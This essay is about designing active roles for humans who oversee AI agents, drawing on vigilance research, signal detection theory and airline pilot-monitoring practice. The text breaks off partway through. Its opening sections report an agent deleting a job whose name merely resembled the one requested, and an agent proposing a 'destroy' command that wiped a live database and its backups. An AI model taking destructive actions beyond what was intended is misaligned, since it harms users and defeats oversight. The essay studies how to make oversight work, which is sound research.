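# Designing active rather than passive human roles in AI oversight

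## Why people who only watch miss errors

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means making a person, the overseer, responsible for noticing and correcting an AI system's errors. Companies and governments treat oversight as a safeguard, but people who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to miss its few failures. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s. Airlines encountered it in automated cockpits and responded by giving the pilot who is not flying a monitoring job with its own duties. Developers of AI agents, programs that carry out a task through a long series of actions, encountered it decades later.

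### Approving an agent's actions

Much of the oversight of agents consists of clicking "approve" on one request after another. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked users by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, and users can still choose to work that way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The errors can also look ordinary. In one case adapted from the company's incident log, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A prompt for that deletion would have looked roughly like what the user had asked for.

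In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses in data engineering, describes losing a live database through a string of such agreements. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state" file listing what it has built. He had moved to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. Without it, the agent set out to create about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. He had switched off permission prompts, so the work began while he was still puzzling over the number. He stopped it and told the agent to remove the new resources, leave production alone and show him the list first.

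Grigorev then copied his old files across and did not notice that the agent had unpacked the real state file into the working folder. When the agent proposed replacing the tedious deletions with one "destroy" command, he thought that made sense and agreed. The command deleted the production database and its backups, and he recovered the data only because Amazon's cloud service had kept a hidden copy. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that Grigorev later wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent".

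Grigorev's role was passive. An overseer in a passive role watches or approves what a system does and doesn't have to produce anything unless something looks wrong. An active role requires the overseer to produce something of their own, such as a prediction, a judgment or part of the work. If Grigorev had needed to write down which resources the command would delete before he could approve it, his role would have been active, and he would have had a reason to open the state file.

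A system with a person *in the loop* waits for that person to act, while a system with a person *on the loop* carries on unless the person steps in. Grigorev was on the loop when the hundred resources began to appear. He was in effect in the loop when he lost the database, because the agent had waited for his answer about the destroy command. Being in the loop therefore does not make a role active. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) similarly complain that jobs consisting of approving a computer's predetermined decision put a veneer of human oversight on an essentially automated process.

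Usage figures suggest that the kind of request matters. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, and a plan gives a reader more to disagree with than a single command does. Neither figure measures how many errors people caught, which would require experiments where someone knows where the errors are.

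### Mackworth's clock

The first experiments on this problem came out of the Second World War. British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were trained and motivated, but they still missed more blips the longer they watched. The US National Research Council chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why.

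Mackworth built a laboratory stand-in for the radar screen and published his results in 1948. A pointer moved around a plain white face, one step each second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) gives their frequency as twelve every twenty minutes, or one movement in a hundred. Detection fell by about 10% within half an hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals over time the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

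Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. A half-hour break after the first half hour fully restored performance. A telephone message after an hour, encouraging participants to try harder, sharply improved it. But participants did no better when he showed them a second display with an aircraft entering a "danger zone" and warned them to be on high alert there. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University, concludes from these results that interruptions and feedback help, but urging people to concentrate does not. That reading is plausible, but the results don't establish it, because the telephone message both interrupted participants and urged them to try harder.

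The clock finding carries over only partly to approval prompts, because a skipped step is gone in a moment, whereas a prompt stays on the screen until the user answers it. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded from the research up to 1971 that detections do not decline at all when signals stay put. Performance on prompts does seem to decline, since people in Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as their sessions grew longer. But a user can reread a command at leisure, while a radar observer cannot look again at a blip that has vanished, so the failures must have a cause other than eyesight or timing.

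### Failing to see and failing to object

An overseer can miss an error by failing to tell it from correct work, or by half-noticing something and letting it pass. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers took up in the early 1960s, separates these with two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of real errors that the overseer flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct items that the overseer wrongly flags. The theory treats each item as giving the overseer some impression of wrongness, stronger or weaker. Impressions from correct items and from errors form two overlapping bell curves, and the overseer flags anything above a personal threshold. Two measures follow:

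d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is about 1.28 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two curves, and someone who flags items at random scores 0. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A value of 0 means the overseer leans neither way, and a positive value means the overseer is reluctant to flag.

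In an invented example, an overseer checks 1,000 actions, 20 of which are errors. At the start of the day, the hit rate (H) is 0.90 and the false-alarm rate (F) is 0.10, so the overseer catches 18 errors and wrongly stops 98 correct actions. Sensitivity is about 2.56 and the criterion is 0. In the afternoon, the overseer checks another 1,000 actions with 20 errors. H has fallen to 0.70 and F to 0.03, so the overseer catches 14 errors and wrongly stops about 29 correct actions.

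| | H | F | d' | c | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 | 2 of 20 |
| Afternoon | 0.70 | 0.03 | 2.40 | 0.68 | 6 of 20 |

Missed errors have tripled, although the overseer's sensitivity, the ability to tell errors from correct output, has barely changed; the overseer has become readier to say "fine". Even if sensitivity had stayed at 2.56, the stricter threshold for flagging an error would alone have lowered the hit rate to about 0.75. A manager who didn't know the true errors would notice only that the overseer had become quicker to agree and raised fewer pointless objections.

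Researchers have argued for sixty years over how well this picture fits real decrements, and *The vigilance decrement* traces the debate. In 1963 Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity did fall. A 1977 survey of the field concluded that the criterion nearly always tightens with time and that sensitivity drops only in some tasks, but a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found losses of sensitivity in the great majority. Critics answered in 2016 that many modern tasks are so easy that false alarms start near zero. If F has no room to fall, a stricter criterion lowers only H, and the formula gives a lower sensitivity even though sensitivity hasn't changed. People may also stop looking for a while. When researchers reanalyzed one large data set to allow for such lapses, they found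 evidence for lapses rather than lost sensitivity.

The shift in criterion is the most consistent of the three findings. It probably happens because observers start out overestimating how common signals are, then report fewer as they learn the actual rate. Someone overseeing a good AI system could easily come to report fewer errors in the same way. The prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, makes the problem worse.

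### Whether effort could fix it

Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that no one can sustain perfect attention, whatever their training or motivation. They cite neural evidence that attention works in pulses, with processing rising and falling several times a second, and that the brain networks and chemical systems that support it fluctuate and need recovery. They also cite behavioral evidence, such as the finding that lifeguards get markedly worse at detecting drowning swimmers within ten minutes of continuous watching, regardless of experience.

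Elite soldiers and experienced meditators hold their attention for longer than most people, and the drug modafinil reduces the decrement. Sharpe and Tyndall regard these apparent exceptions as cases of better-managed attention in which the underlying limit remains, because elite performers' attention still fluctuates when measured closely.

This argument depends heavily on the word "perfect". An overseer can read a prompt that waits for an answer without unbroken attention at the scale of milliseconds, and the neural evidence is little help in predicting how many errors an ordinary overseer will miss in an afternoon. The lifeguard findings matter more for design because they concern a failure serious enough to lead to deaths, even though the people watching knew the stakes. Sharpe and Tyndall advise giving continuous watching to machines and keeping people for judgments that depend on context.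 A detection system can watch the pool while the lifeguard decides whether a motionless swimmer is drowning or holding their breath. Sharpe and Tyndall add that taking people out of monitoring altogether would leave nobody to notice when the automation fails.

### What automation adds

Mackworth's participants had no machine doing the work for them. Overseers of automated systems do, and researchers have names for the troubles that follow.

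Automation complacency means checking a system less than its error rate warrants because it usually works. A programmer who has merged fifty clean changes from an AI tool may merge the next one without reading it. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

Automation bias means following a system's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a radiologist might see that the software has marked a scan as clear and never examine the part of the lung where the tumor is.

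Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Grigorev lacked it when he agreed to the destroy command without knowing that the folder now held his production state file.

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have not been taking part in a task take over slowly or poorly. For example, if a car has steered itself for an hour and then skids, the driver who has to correct it must work out the road, the speed and the feel of the wheel all at once.

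Well before AI agents existed, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why such failures go together. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

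Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. After enough time spent monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. People also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall knowledge best when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of monitors could not be expected to have.

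Even a well-practiced expert needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see how the plant was behaving. Someone monitoring the process who must act at once has no such preparation and has to decide with very little information.

Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to argue that nobody can watch a source for more than about half an hour if little happens on it, so alarms have to do the watching, and somebody must then notice when an alarm fails. She observed that keeping a written log does not solve this, because operators can write down numbers without taking them in. Nor can they verify a computer's decisions as it makes them if the plant installed it because it decides faster and weighs more factors than they can. They can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. She concluded that automation,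 paradoxically, gives the operator a task that only somebody actively controlling the process could do.

*Ironies of Automation* argues from other people's studies and observation of plants, and it does not measure how large any of these effects is. Thirty years later, another review, *The ironies of automation*, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Grigorev's accident fits only half of the argument. He teaches Terraform and his skill had not faded, but he lacked the running picture. He told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production file into that folder and then run the destroy command, because he knew exactly what it would do.

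Bainbridge's remedies anticipate several later proposals. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical. Where people must check a computer's decisions, the computer should reach them by methods and at a speed that people can follow. She rejected making the automatic system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She also pointed out that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

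### What the law asks, and five answers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for most high-risk uses were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so the binding date is best taken from the current text of the Act.

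These requirements cover what an overseer is able to do, so a person could meet all of them and still do nothing but click "approve". Manheim and Homewood object that the Act presents oversight as effective without giving evidence or clearly defining what oversight requires, which leaves the definition to standards bodies.

There are five main views of what an overseer should do instead of simply watching:

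- Overseers should monitor by a trained method, as airline pilots do, predicting what the system will do, comparing that with what it does and speaking up about any difference.
- They should keep part of the task, continuously or in regular spells, so that they stay in practice and know the current state of the work.
- They should record their own judgment before they see the AI's output, so that its answer cannot replace their search for evidence.
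- Their employers should test them with planted errors, known mistakes inserted into the work, which give them something to find and show how much they miss.
- They should leave routine checking to automated systems and save their attention for a few important decisions.

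## The case for training monitors to predict, compare and speak up

Airlines hold the first of these five views. On each airline flight, one pilot, the "pilot flying", controls the flight path, and the other, the "pilot monitoring", checks it and speaks up. Either pilot may take either role, so both need to be good at monitoring. Airlines regard monitoring as a task like landing, which some pilots do better than others and which instructors can teach and grade. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, describes the task as observing and interpreting flight information, adapting to changes, communicating deviations and intervening when necessary, so watching the instruments is only a small part of it.

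### How "pilot not flying" became "pilot monitoring"

Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". In 2003, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) emphasized "pilot monitoring" instead in Advisory Circular 120-71A, its guidance on standard cockpit procedures. It reasoned that the name should describe what the pilot does. Many airlines adopted the new name and wrote at least some monitoring duties into their manuals.

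Accidents prompted the change. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami spent about four minutes on a landing-gear light that would not come on. During that time, one of them apparently bumped the control column and switched off the autopilot's altitude hold. No one noticed the descent, and the aircraft crashed in the Everglades.

The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) collects statistics on poor monitoring in aviation accidents. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents involving crew error and found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 31. In 1998 the foundation found inadequate monitoring and cross-checking in 63% of approach and landing accidents. The share varies widely between studies. Among accidents in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground, one study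 found monitoring problems in 31 of 108, and another found them in 12 of 24.

The new name did not solve the problem. In 2009 the crew of a Colgan Air flight in New York State failed to notice their airspeed drop by 50 knots in 22 seconds. The aircraft stalled and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. Colgan's guidance to its pilots mentioned monitoring, but the company had no training devoted to it. In 2013 the FAA ordered airlines to add monitoring to their scenario-based training by March 2019.

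The foundation considers even "pilot monitoring" a flawed name, because it suggests that the pilot flying need not monitor. It proposes that both pilots treat the flight path as their first responsibility, ahead of radio calls and aircraft systems. The pilot flying controls and monitors it, while the pilot monitoring watches it and immediately raises any concern.

### The method

The foundation distinguishes looking *at* an instrument from looking *for* something on it. A pilot who is looking for something must already know what ought to be there, so the method starts before anything has happened:

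1. The pilot flying briefs the intended path, precisely enough that the other pilot could notice a departure from it. For example, the pilot flying might name the latest point at which the descent should begin and ask for a reminder if they seem likely to miss it.
2. Both pilots predict the next state of the aircraft, including what the autopilot will do.
3. They look for evidence, resting their eyes on an indication for at least half a second. They also check it against an independent source, because a display can be wrong.
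4. They compare the evidence with the prediction.
5. The pilot monitoring calls out any difference, preferably while it is still a trend. "Are we slow?" is enough, and the pilot flying should answer that they are correcting it.
6. If nothing changes, the pilot monitoring escalates. A scheme from 1995 runs from a probing question through an alert and a challenge to an emergency warning. If words fail, the pilot monitoring intervenes.

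Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) gives similar advice in *Monitoring Matters* (2013), which came out of a group that included seven British airlines. The CAA published it with videos that reconstruct serious incidents for classroom use. One practice it recommends is to stay in the loop by mentally flying the aircraft while the autopilot or the other pilot flies it. A pilot who does this keeps working out what the controls should do next, so the role is active in the sense used here even though the pilot is not moving the controls.

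### Choosing when to watch closely

Nobody can work this hard for a whole flight. The Flight Safety Foundation therefore divides flights into "areas of vulnerability", based on how likely a deviation is and how much harm it could do before the crew corrected it. Vulnerability is high when the aircraft is turning, changing speed, starting a climb or descent, within 1,000 feet of leveling off, or close to the ground. It is medium during the rest of a climb or descent. It is low in steady cruise above 10,000 feet and when the aircraft is stopped on a taxiway with the brakes set.

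The foundation couldn't find a number for how often pilots should check their instruments in each area, so it uses hand-flying as the measure. Pilots should look about as often in a low area as they would when flying straight and level by hand, and in a high area as often as they would when steering the aircraft through the change themselves.

The areas also determine when each pilot may do other work. When vulnerability is high, both pilots attend to the flight path, and the pilot monitoring turns away only briefly, for jobs that can't wait. When it is medium, the pilot monitoring may do short, essential jobs, such as reprogramming the route. When it is low, either pilot may do paperwork or eat while the other watches the path, and both should finish what they can before the next busy period. A pilot who has to look away announces it, and announces their return. Crews can also move to an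 area of lower vulnerability. If a fault appears during an approach, for instance, they can abandon the approach, climb, and level off to deal with it.

One crew's report to NASA's confidential safety reporting system shows why someone needs to keep watch even during a calm part of a flight. The crew was cruising at 33,000 feet when the flight attendants reported a water leak in a lavatory. The captain asked the first officer, who was flying, to look up how to shut the water off, and both pilots became absorbed in the problem. The flight had been in a low-risk phase until a 60-degree turn came up, and neither pilot was watching for it. They missed the turn and ended up 15 to 20 nautical miles off course.

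### A climb to 13,000 feet

Suppose an airliner is level at 10,000 feet with the autopilot on, and air traffic control clears it to 13,000. If it climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, the whole climb takes a minute and a half, and the last 1,000 feet take 30 seconds. Under the foundation's suggested procedure, the work would divide roughly like this:

| Moment | Vulnerability | Pilot flying | Pilot monitoring |
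|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance arrives | Low, about to rise | Sets 13,000 in the altitude window and points to it | Reads the clearance back to the controller, then points to the new altitude and confirms it |
| Climb begins | High | Selects the climb mode, points to the mode display and reads it aloud with the target altitude | Checks the mode and that the aircraft is climbing |
| Up to 12,000 feet | Medium | Stays with the flight path | May do a short essential job after announcing it |
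| 12,000 feet | High | Calls "1,000 to go" and names the mode that should come next, altitude hold | Calls the present and target altitudes, with no other work in hand |
| 13,000 feet | High | Reads the new mode aloud | Checks that the aircraft has stopped climbing |

The call at 12,000 feet contains a prediction that both pilots can compare with the display half a minute later. If the autopilot fails to level off, the expected mode will not appear, and either pilot can say so at once. A crew that had predicted nothing might wait until the altimeter looked wrong. Fifteen seconds after the missed level-off, they would be 500 feet too high, half the 1,000 feet that controllers commonly keep between aircraft vertically.

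Another crew's report describes the kind of error this procedure should catch. Their Airbus was descending through a series of altitude limits when the captain adjusted the descent and re-engaged the automatic profile. Both pilots believed everything was set and started a discussion, but the autopilot had switched to a different mode. They crossed one point at 14,000 feet when they should have been between 15,000 and 16,000. The display had correctly shown the active mode all along, but neither pilot had made a point of checking it.

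### Questions instead of a scan

In *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020) reject the idea that good monitoring consists of a good scan, the regular pattern in which pilots learn early to move their eyes around the instruments. Their review, written for NASA, covered studies that tracked pilots' eyes. These studies found a few recognizable patterns among the basic instruments during hand-flown approaches, but no one had found a meaningful pattern across the whole flight deck or an account of expertise based on eye movements. The two pilots also tended to look at much the same things, when it would be better for them to cover different ones.

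Their alternative is "sense-making", in which a pilot combines general knowledge of the aircraft with current information to form a situation model, a mental picture of what is happening and what will happen next. The pilot uses this model to form expectations about where to look and what to find there. If an indication differs from the expectation, the pilot is surprised and looks for an explanation, then corrects either the model or the aircraft. Billman (2025) has since built a tutorial on this basis that teaches pilots to monitor by asking questions and testing expectations.

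Some of the questions have no answer on any display. Suppose an aircraft at 16,000 feet must cross a point 15 nautical miles ahead at 10,000 feet. A common rule of thumb allows three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet of descent, so the aircraft needs about 18. A pilot could scan every instrument perfectly, see only normal readings and still miss the problem. The pilot would catch it by asking "will we make it?", in time to slow down, descend more steeply or tell the controller.

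A 2007 experiment supports the distinction between looking and understanding. Nadine Sarter and two colleagues tracked the eyes of experienced pilots in a simulator. During the climb, the experimenters made the display show the wrong autopilot mode. About two thirds of the pilots looked straight at it, and none reported it, although they had been told to report anything odd. Better scanning could only have made the remaining third look at the display too, and looking hadn't led the others to report the error.

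Noticing a warning can fail to help for the same reason. In *Designing a Better Error Trap*, Berman and Dismukes (2010) describe the 2005 Helios Airways flight whose pilots lost consciousness from lack of oxygen after the cabin failed to pressurize. On that aircraft, the same horn warns of low cabin pressure and of an incorrect takeoff setting. Pilots hear it as a takeoff warning during tests before every flight, so a crew can hear the horn and still draw the wrong conclusion.

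Good questions therefore depend on knowing how the automation works. Investigators of the 2013 Asiana Airlines crash at San Francisco found that the pilot flying misunderstood how the autopilot and automatic throttle interacted, and had switched off automatic speed control without realizing it. He would have wrongly predicted that the aircraft would control its own speed. To find such gaps, the foundation suggests asking pilots in training to name the autopilot's next mode before it appears. Doing this reliably, unlike reading out the current mode, requires understanding the system.

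Alexey Grigorev's loss of his database fits this account well. He stopped the agent when it began creating far more than he expected, but he had no expectation about what the "destroy" command would delete, so nothing in that request surprised him.

Sense-making also takes time and attention, which the crew has to ration. Mumaw and colleagues describe a pilot repeatedly deciding whether the current job is finished and which one to attend to next. They count this as part of monitoring, along with telling the other pilot what to expect. Feary, Mumaw and Billman (2020) told a pilots' union in their talk *Monitoring for Flight Path Management* that monitoring is neither vigilance nor effort, and that complete awareness throughout a duty period isn't possible.

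### What observers saw on sixty flights

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, tested how well crews monitor in practice. Observers rode in the cockpit on 60 ordinary flights at three large airlines and noted every deviation from prescribed procedure. They counted 899 deviations, of which 391 were in monitoring, 194 in checklist use and 314 in other procedures. Every flight had at least one monitoring deviation, and one flight had 19.

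Most were minor, but some could have had serious consequences. One first officer was looking down as the aircraft crossed a runway. On another flight, neither pilot noticed a wrong heading on the autopilot panel as they prepared to take off.

The most common monitoring deviation was a late or omitted callout, which occurred in 211 cases. In 137 of those, the callout was "1,000 feet to go", which is central to the climb procedure above. Crews either omitted it or made it only after an automatic chime reminded them. A call made after the chime is no longer a prediction, and pilots can make it without thinking about the altitude. The Flight Safety Foundation estimates that crews miss this call about a third of the time, and asks whether airlines should redesign it. Giving someone an active task evidently doesn't guarantee that they will do it, or think while doing it.

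The study also counted how often the pilot monitoring "trapped" a deviation by the pilot flying. Captains in the monitoring role trapped 27.9%, and first officers 12.1%. Both figures are low, but they probably understate how well crews catch dangerous errors. A pilot may notice a trivial lapse and sensibly let it go, and simulator research has found that pilots are more likely to challenge high-risk errors. However, these crews knew an observer was sitting behind them, which ought to have made them more careful than usual.

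The gap between captains and first officers is more useful for design than either figure. Captains generally have more experience and may notice more errors. But the simulator studies also found that captains correct a colleague with commands while first officers hint, and that first officers hold back when a correction would embarrass the captain. In signal detection terms, some of the first officers' misses come from a stricter criterion, a greater reluctance to flag what they have seen, which training them to notice more errors would not fix.

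Dismukes and Berman doubt that telling first officers to challenge captains is enough. They praise captains who begin a trip by saying that they expect to make mistakes and that the first officer's job is to catch them. The foundation adds that the pilot flying should use the briefing to ask for specific corrections and thank the pilot monitoring for a good catch. These practices make a false alarm less awkward, so the pilot monitoring can more easily speak up before being certain.

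### Whether better monitoring prevents accidents

The accident statistics are weaker evidence than they look. If a crew's error leads to an accident, then by definition nobody corrected it in time, so investigators will find inadequate monitoring in most such cases, whether or not training could have improved it. Showing that poor monitoring raises the risk requires comparing accident flights with ordinary ones, and Dismukes and Berman found lapses on every ordinary flight they observed.

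Mumaw notes that analysts of accidents and incidents involving lost awareness often identified other causes too, including badly designed alerts, poor safety culture and faulty data. Perfect monitoring might have saved some of these crews, but better alerts might have saved them just as well.

Audits of normal flights allow a fairer comparison. In more than 15,000 observations from airlines around the world, auditors rated each crew's monitoring and recorded how the crew handled errors. Crews whose monitoring before takeoff was rated "poor" mismanaged an average of 2.1 errors per flight, compared with 1.3 for "marginal" crews and 0.7 for both "good" and "outstanding" crews. This is the best evidence that better monitoring is associated with greater safety on ordinary flights, although the benefit seems to level off once monitoring is good.

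The Flight Safety Foundation acknowledges that this is only a correlation. Fatigue or overload could make a crew both monitor badly and mismanage its errors. The same auditors also judged both monitoring and error management. An auditor who had just watched a crew overlook a mistake would have good reason to rate its monitoring lower, so the two measures partly overlap.

There is less evidence that *improving* monitoring reduces errors. The most direct evidence comes from programs to keep aircraft at their assigned altitudes, which strengthen the monitoring role and have pilots announce their intentions and actions. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Altitude Deviations* reports that several airlines significantly reduced deviations after introducing these programs. This is encouraging because it concerns errors on actual flights. But the programs change several things at once, and an airline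 that starts one has usually just become worried about altitude, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from monitoring.

In the most recent assessments, industry-wide results were disappointing. Sumwalt (2013), then a member of the US safety board, told an audience that nothing done so far had produced widespread improvement in monitoring. The foundation reached a similar conclusion a year later. Both were judging a period in which many airlines had changed the job title and the manual but not the training, so their conclusions are stronger evidence against relabeling the job than against the training method.

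Mumaw and colleagues looked for evidence on the training itself in five fields where people must keep track of a changing situation: aviation, medicine, air traffic control, driving and elite sport. Two aviation projects seemed most informative. One trained crews to brief a monitoring plan, including what each pilot would say aloud, and then to discuss problems, argue for a course of action and resolve disagreements. The other identified the skills behind situation awareness, built a course around them and evaluated it in realistic simulator scenarios. Medical courses, mainly in surgery, taught trainees to notice the information that matters most to a decision, and driving courses taught them to anticipate hazards.

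From these studies, Mumaw and colleagues recommend cycles of training in which pilots learn a concept, receive a briefing, fly a simulation and then discuss it. They call this approach promising and likely to be powerful, but that is an expert judgment rather than a measured effect. They are much more certain that urging pilots to remain vigilant won't work. Monitoring does seem to involve skills that training could teach. *Cognitive Engineering in Training* identified some that pilots pick up from experience but not from their courses, so newer pilots probably lack them.

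Accidents are too rare to show in a trial whether a training course works. Researchers could instead give the course to a randomly chosen half of a group of crews, introduce errors in a simulator and compare how many each half caught. They would also have to count false alarms, since pilots who have just taken a course on speaking up may speak up more often without getting better at spotting errors. A good result would justify the airlines' confidence in the training far better than accident reports could.

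### Minds that wander

The most serious doubt about the airline view is whether people can keep predicting and comparing when the automation almost always does what they predict. To investigate this, the psychologists Stephen Casner of NASA and Jonathan Schooler of the University of California, Santa Barbara, asked pilots what they were thinking about.

*Thoughts in Flight* (2013) studied 18 airline pilots as they flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, choosing freely between two levels of automation. The experimenters periodically asked whether the pilots were thinking about the immediate task, the wider flight (such as planning ahead) or something else. At the higher level of automation, thoughts about the immediate task fell from 50% to 27%, while thoughts about the wider flight rose from 29% to 56%. Designers of automation hope for this shift, and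 monitors need to think about the wider flight in order to predict.

When everything was going to plan, 21% of the pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight, compared with 7% when they were struggling. The figure reached 25% when they weren't interacting with the automation. The pilots picked their own level of automation, so they may have chosen more of it when they already had time to think ahead. The effect of a smooth flight is harder to attribute to another cause, and it is a bad sign for oversight because everything appears to be going to plan until someone notices an error.

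In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) went on to ask whether these lapses cause misses. They observed airline pilots doing routine monitoring in a simulator. Unlike the observers of Mackworth's clock, the pilots did not get steadily worse over time. Some misses followed interruptions by other tasks. When nothing interrupted them, the pilots reported a lot of mind wandering. They often saved it for moments when it would do little visible harm, but when no such moment came, their minds wandered anyway and they missed things.

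The study observed how pilots monitor but did not compare trained pilots with untrained ones. Its results therefore don't fully support the suggestion in UC Santa Barbara's announcement that people are inherently bad at watching computers work and unlikely to improve however carefully employers select and train them. The airline method also addresses some of the problems the study found. Deferring other work at critical moments should reduce the misses that follow interruptions, and pilots who let their thoughts drift only at harmless moments are already roughly applying the method's idea of areas of vulnerability.

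The method helps less when a monitor's mind wanders at the wrong moment. A callout can bring a pilot's attention back, but crews omit callouts, and when an autopilot levels off correctly, nothing shows that nobody was watching. A pilot flying by hand discovers a lapse almost immediately because the aircraft drifts. Casner drew a similar conclusion from the first study, telling The Christian Science Monitor that he would like computers to let pilots take more part in the flying when the flight is running smoothly and the automation requires no input from the crew.

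## The case for leaving the overseer part of the work

Casner's wish that pilots could take more part in the flying belongs to a second view of oversight, which holds that people notice errors best in a task they are partly doing. People who do some of the work have to look at the material. They also notice problems quickly, because their share stops fitting with the rest. A bookkeeper who enters a tenth of the invoices by hand, for instance, knows what this month's invoices look like and has something to compare the software's entries with.

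The experiments behind this view measured people's ability to notice that the automation has gone wrong and their ability to take over once the failure is obvious. An AI agent that deletes the wrong files may well report success, so its overseer depends on the first ability, for which there is less evidence.

### Who gathers, analyzes, chooses and acts

Researchers usually divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A machine can do all or part of any stage. The "level of automation" (some researchers say "degree") is how much of the four stages the machine does.

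Suppose an agent clears unused files out of a company's cloud storage. It can list the files, identify the unused ones, choose which to delete and delete them. The overseer might leave the first two steps to the agent and do the last two, or might only choose which files to delete.

These arrangements can't always be ranked from least to most automated. Suppose we score the machine's share of each stage (gathering, analyzing, choosing and acting) from 0 to 3. One system is more automated than another if it scores at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. By this rule, (3, 3, 1, 0) is more automated than (3, 1, 1, 0), but (3, 0, 0, 3) and (1, 3, 1, 1) can't be ranked because each scores higher at two stages.

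Most of the argument concerns the last two stages, choosing and acting. The researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris used five levels there in a 1995 experiment:

| Level | Who chooses | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The person | The person |
| Decision support | The person, with a recommendation from the system | The person |
| Consent | The system | The system, once the person agrees |
| Veto | The system | The system, unless the person objects |
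| Full automation | The system | The system, with no part for the person |

The system chooses the action whether the overseer has to approve it or can only stop it. An approval prompt puts the overseer at the consent level, in the loop, while an agent that runs until somebody stops it puts the overseer at the veto level, on the loop.

### Taking over when the system stops

Participants in Endsley and Kiris's experiment worked on a car navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. When the system failed and they had to decide for themselves, those who had worked with full automation were slower than those who had worked manually. Intermediate levels of automation slowed decisions less. Later analysts scored the result at −0.84, on a scale where −1 means that performance fell with every step toward more automation. They gave situation awareness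 the same score, but participants' reported workload didn't vary reliably with the level of automation.

People using automation could still report the basic facts on the display, but they understood less of what those facts meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working something out to passively receiving it. Consistent with this, memory research has found that people remember material they have generated better than material they have only read.

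This is good evidence that choosing for oneself helps a person take over. It doesn't show whether choosing also helps people notice errors, because the study measured how fast people decided after the system was gone, and nobody had to detect bad advice.

Endsley and David Kaber then tested more arrangements in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which treats intermediate levels as a way to keep the operator involved. People recovered less well from failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions. But involving a person in a stage doesn't guarantee that it goes better, since performance was worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone.

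A simulated combat task gives some support for leaving the last step to a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets, and under partial automation the pilot still released the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The navigation experiment also found a gain in speed.

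### Controllers who watch and controllers who control

Air traffic control allowed a more direct comparison. In the 1990s, planners proposed a system called Free Flight, in which pilots would keep their own aircraft apart and controllers would mostly watch. Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested how this would affect controllers in a 2001 experiment.

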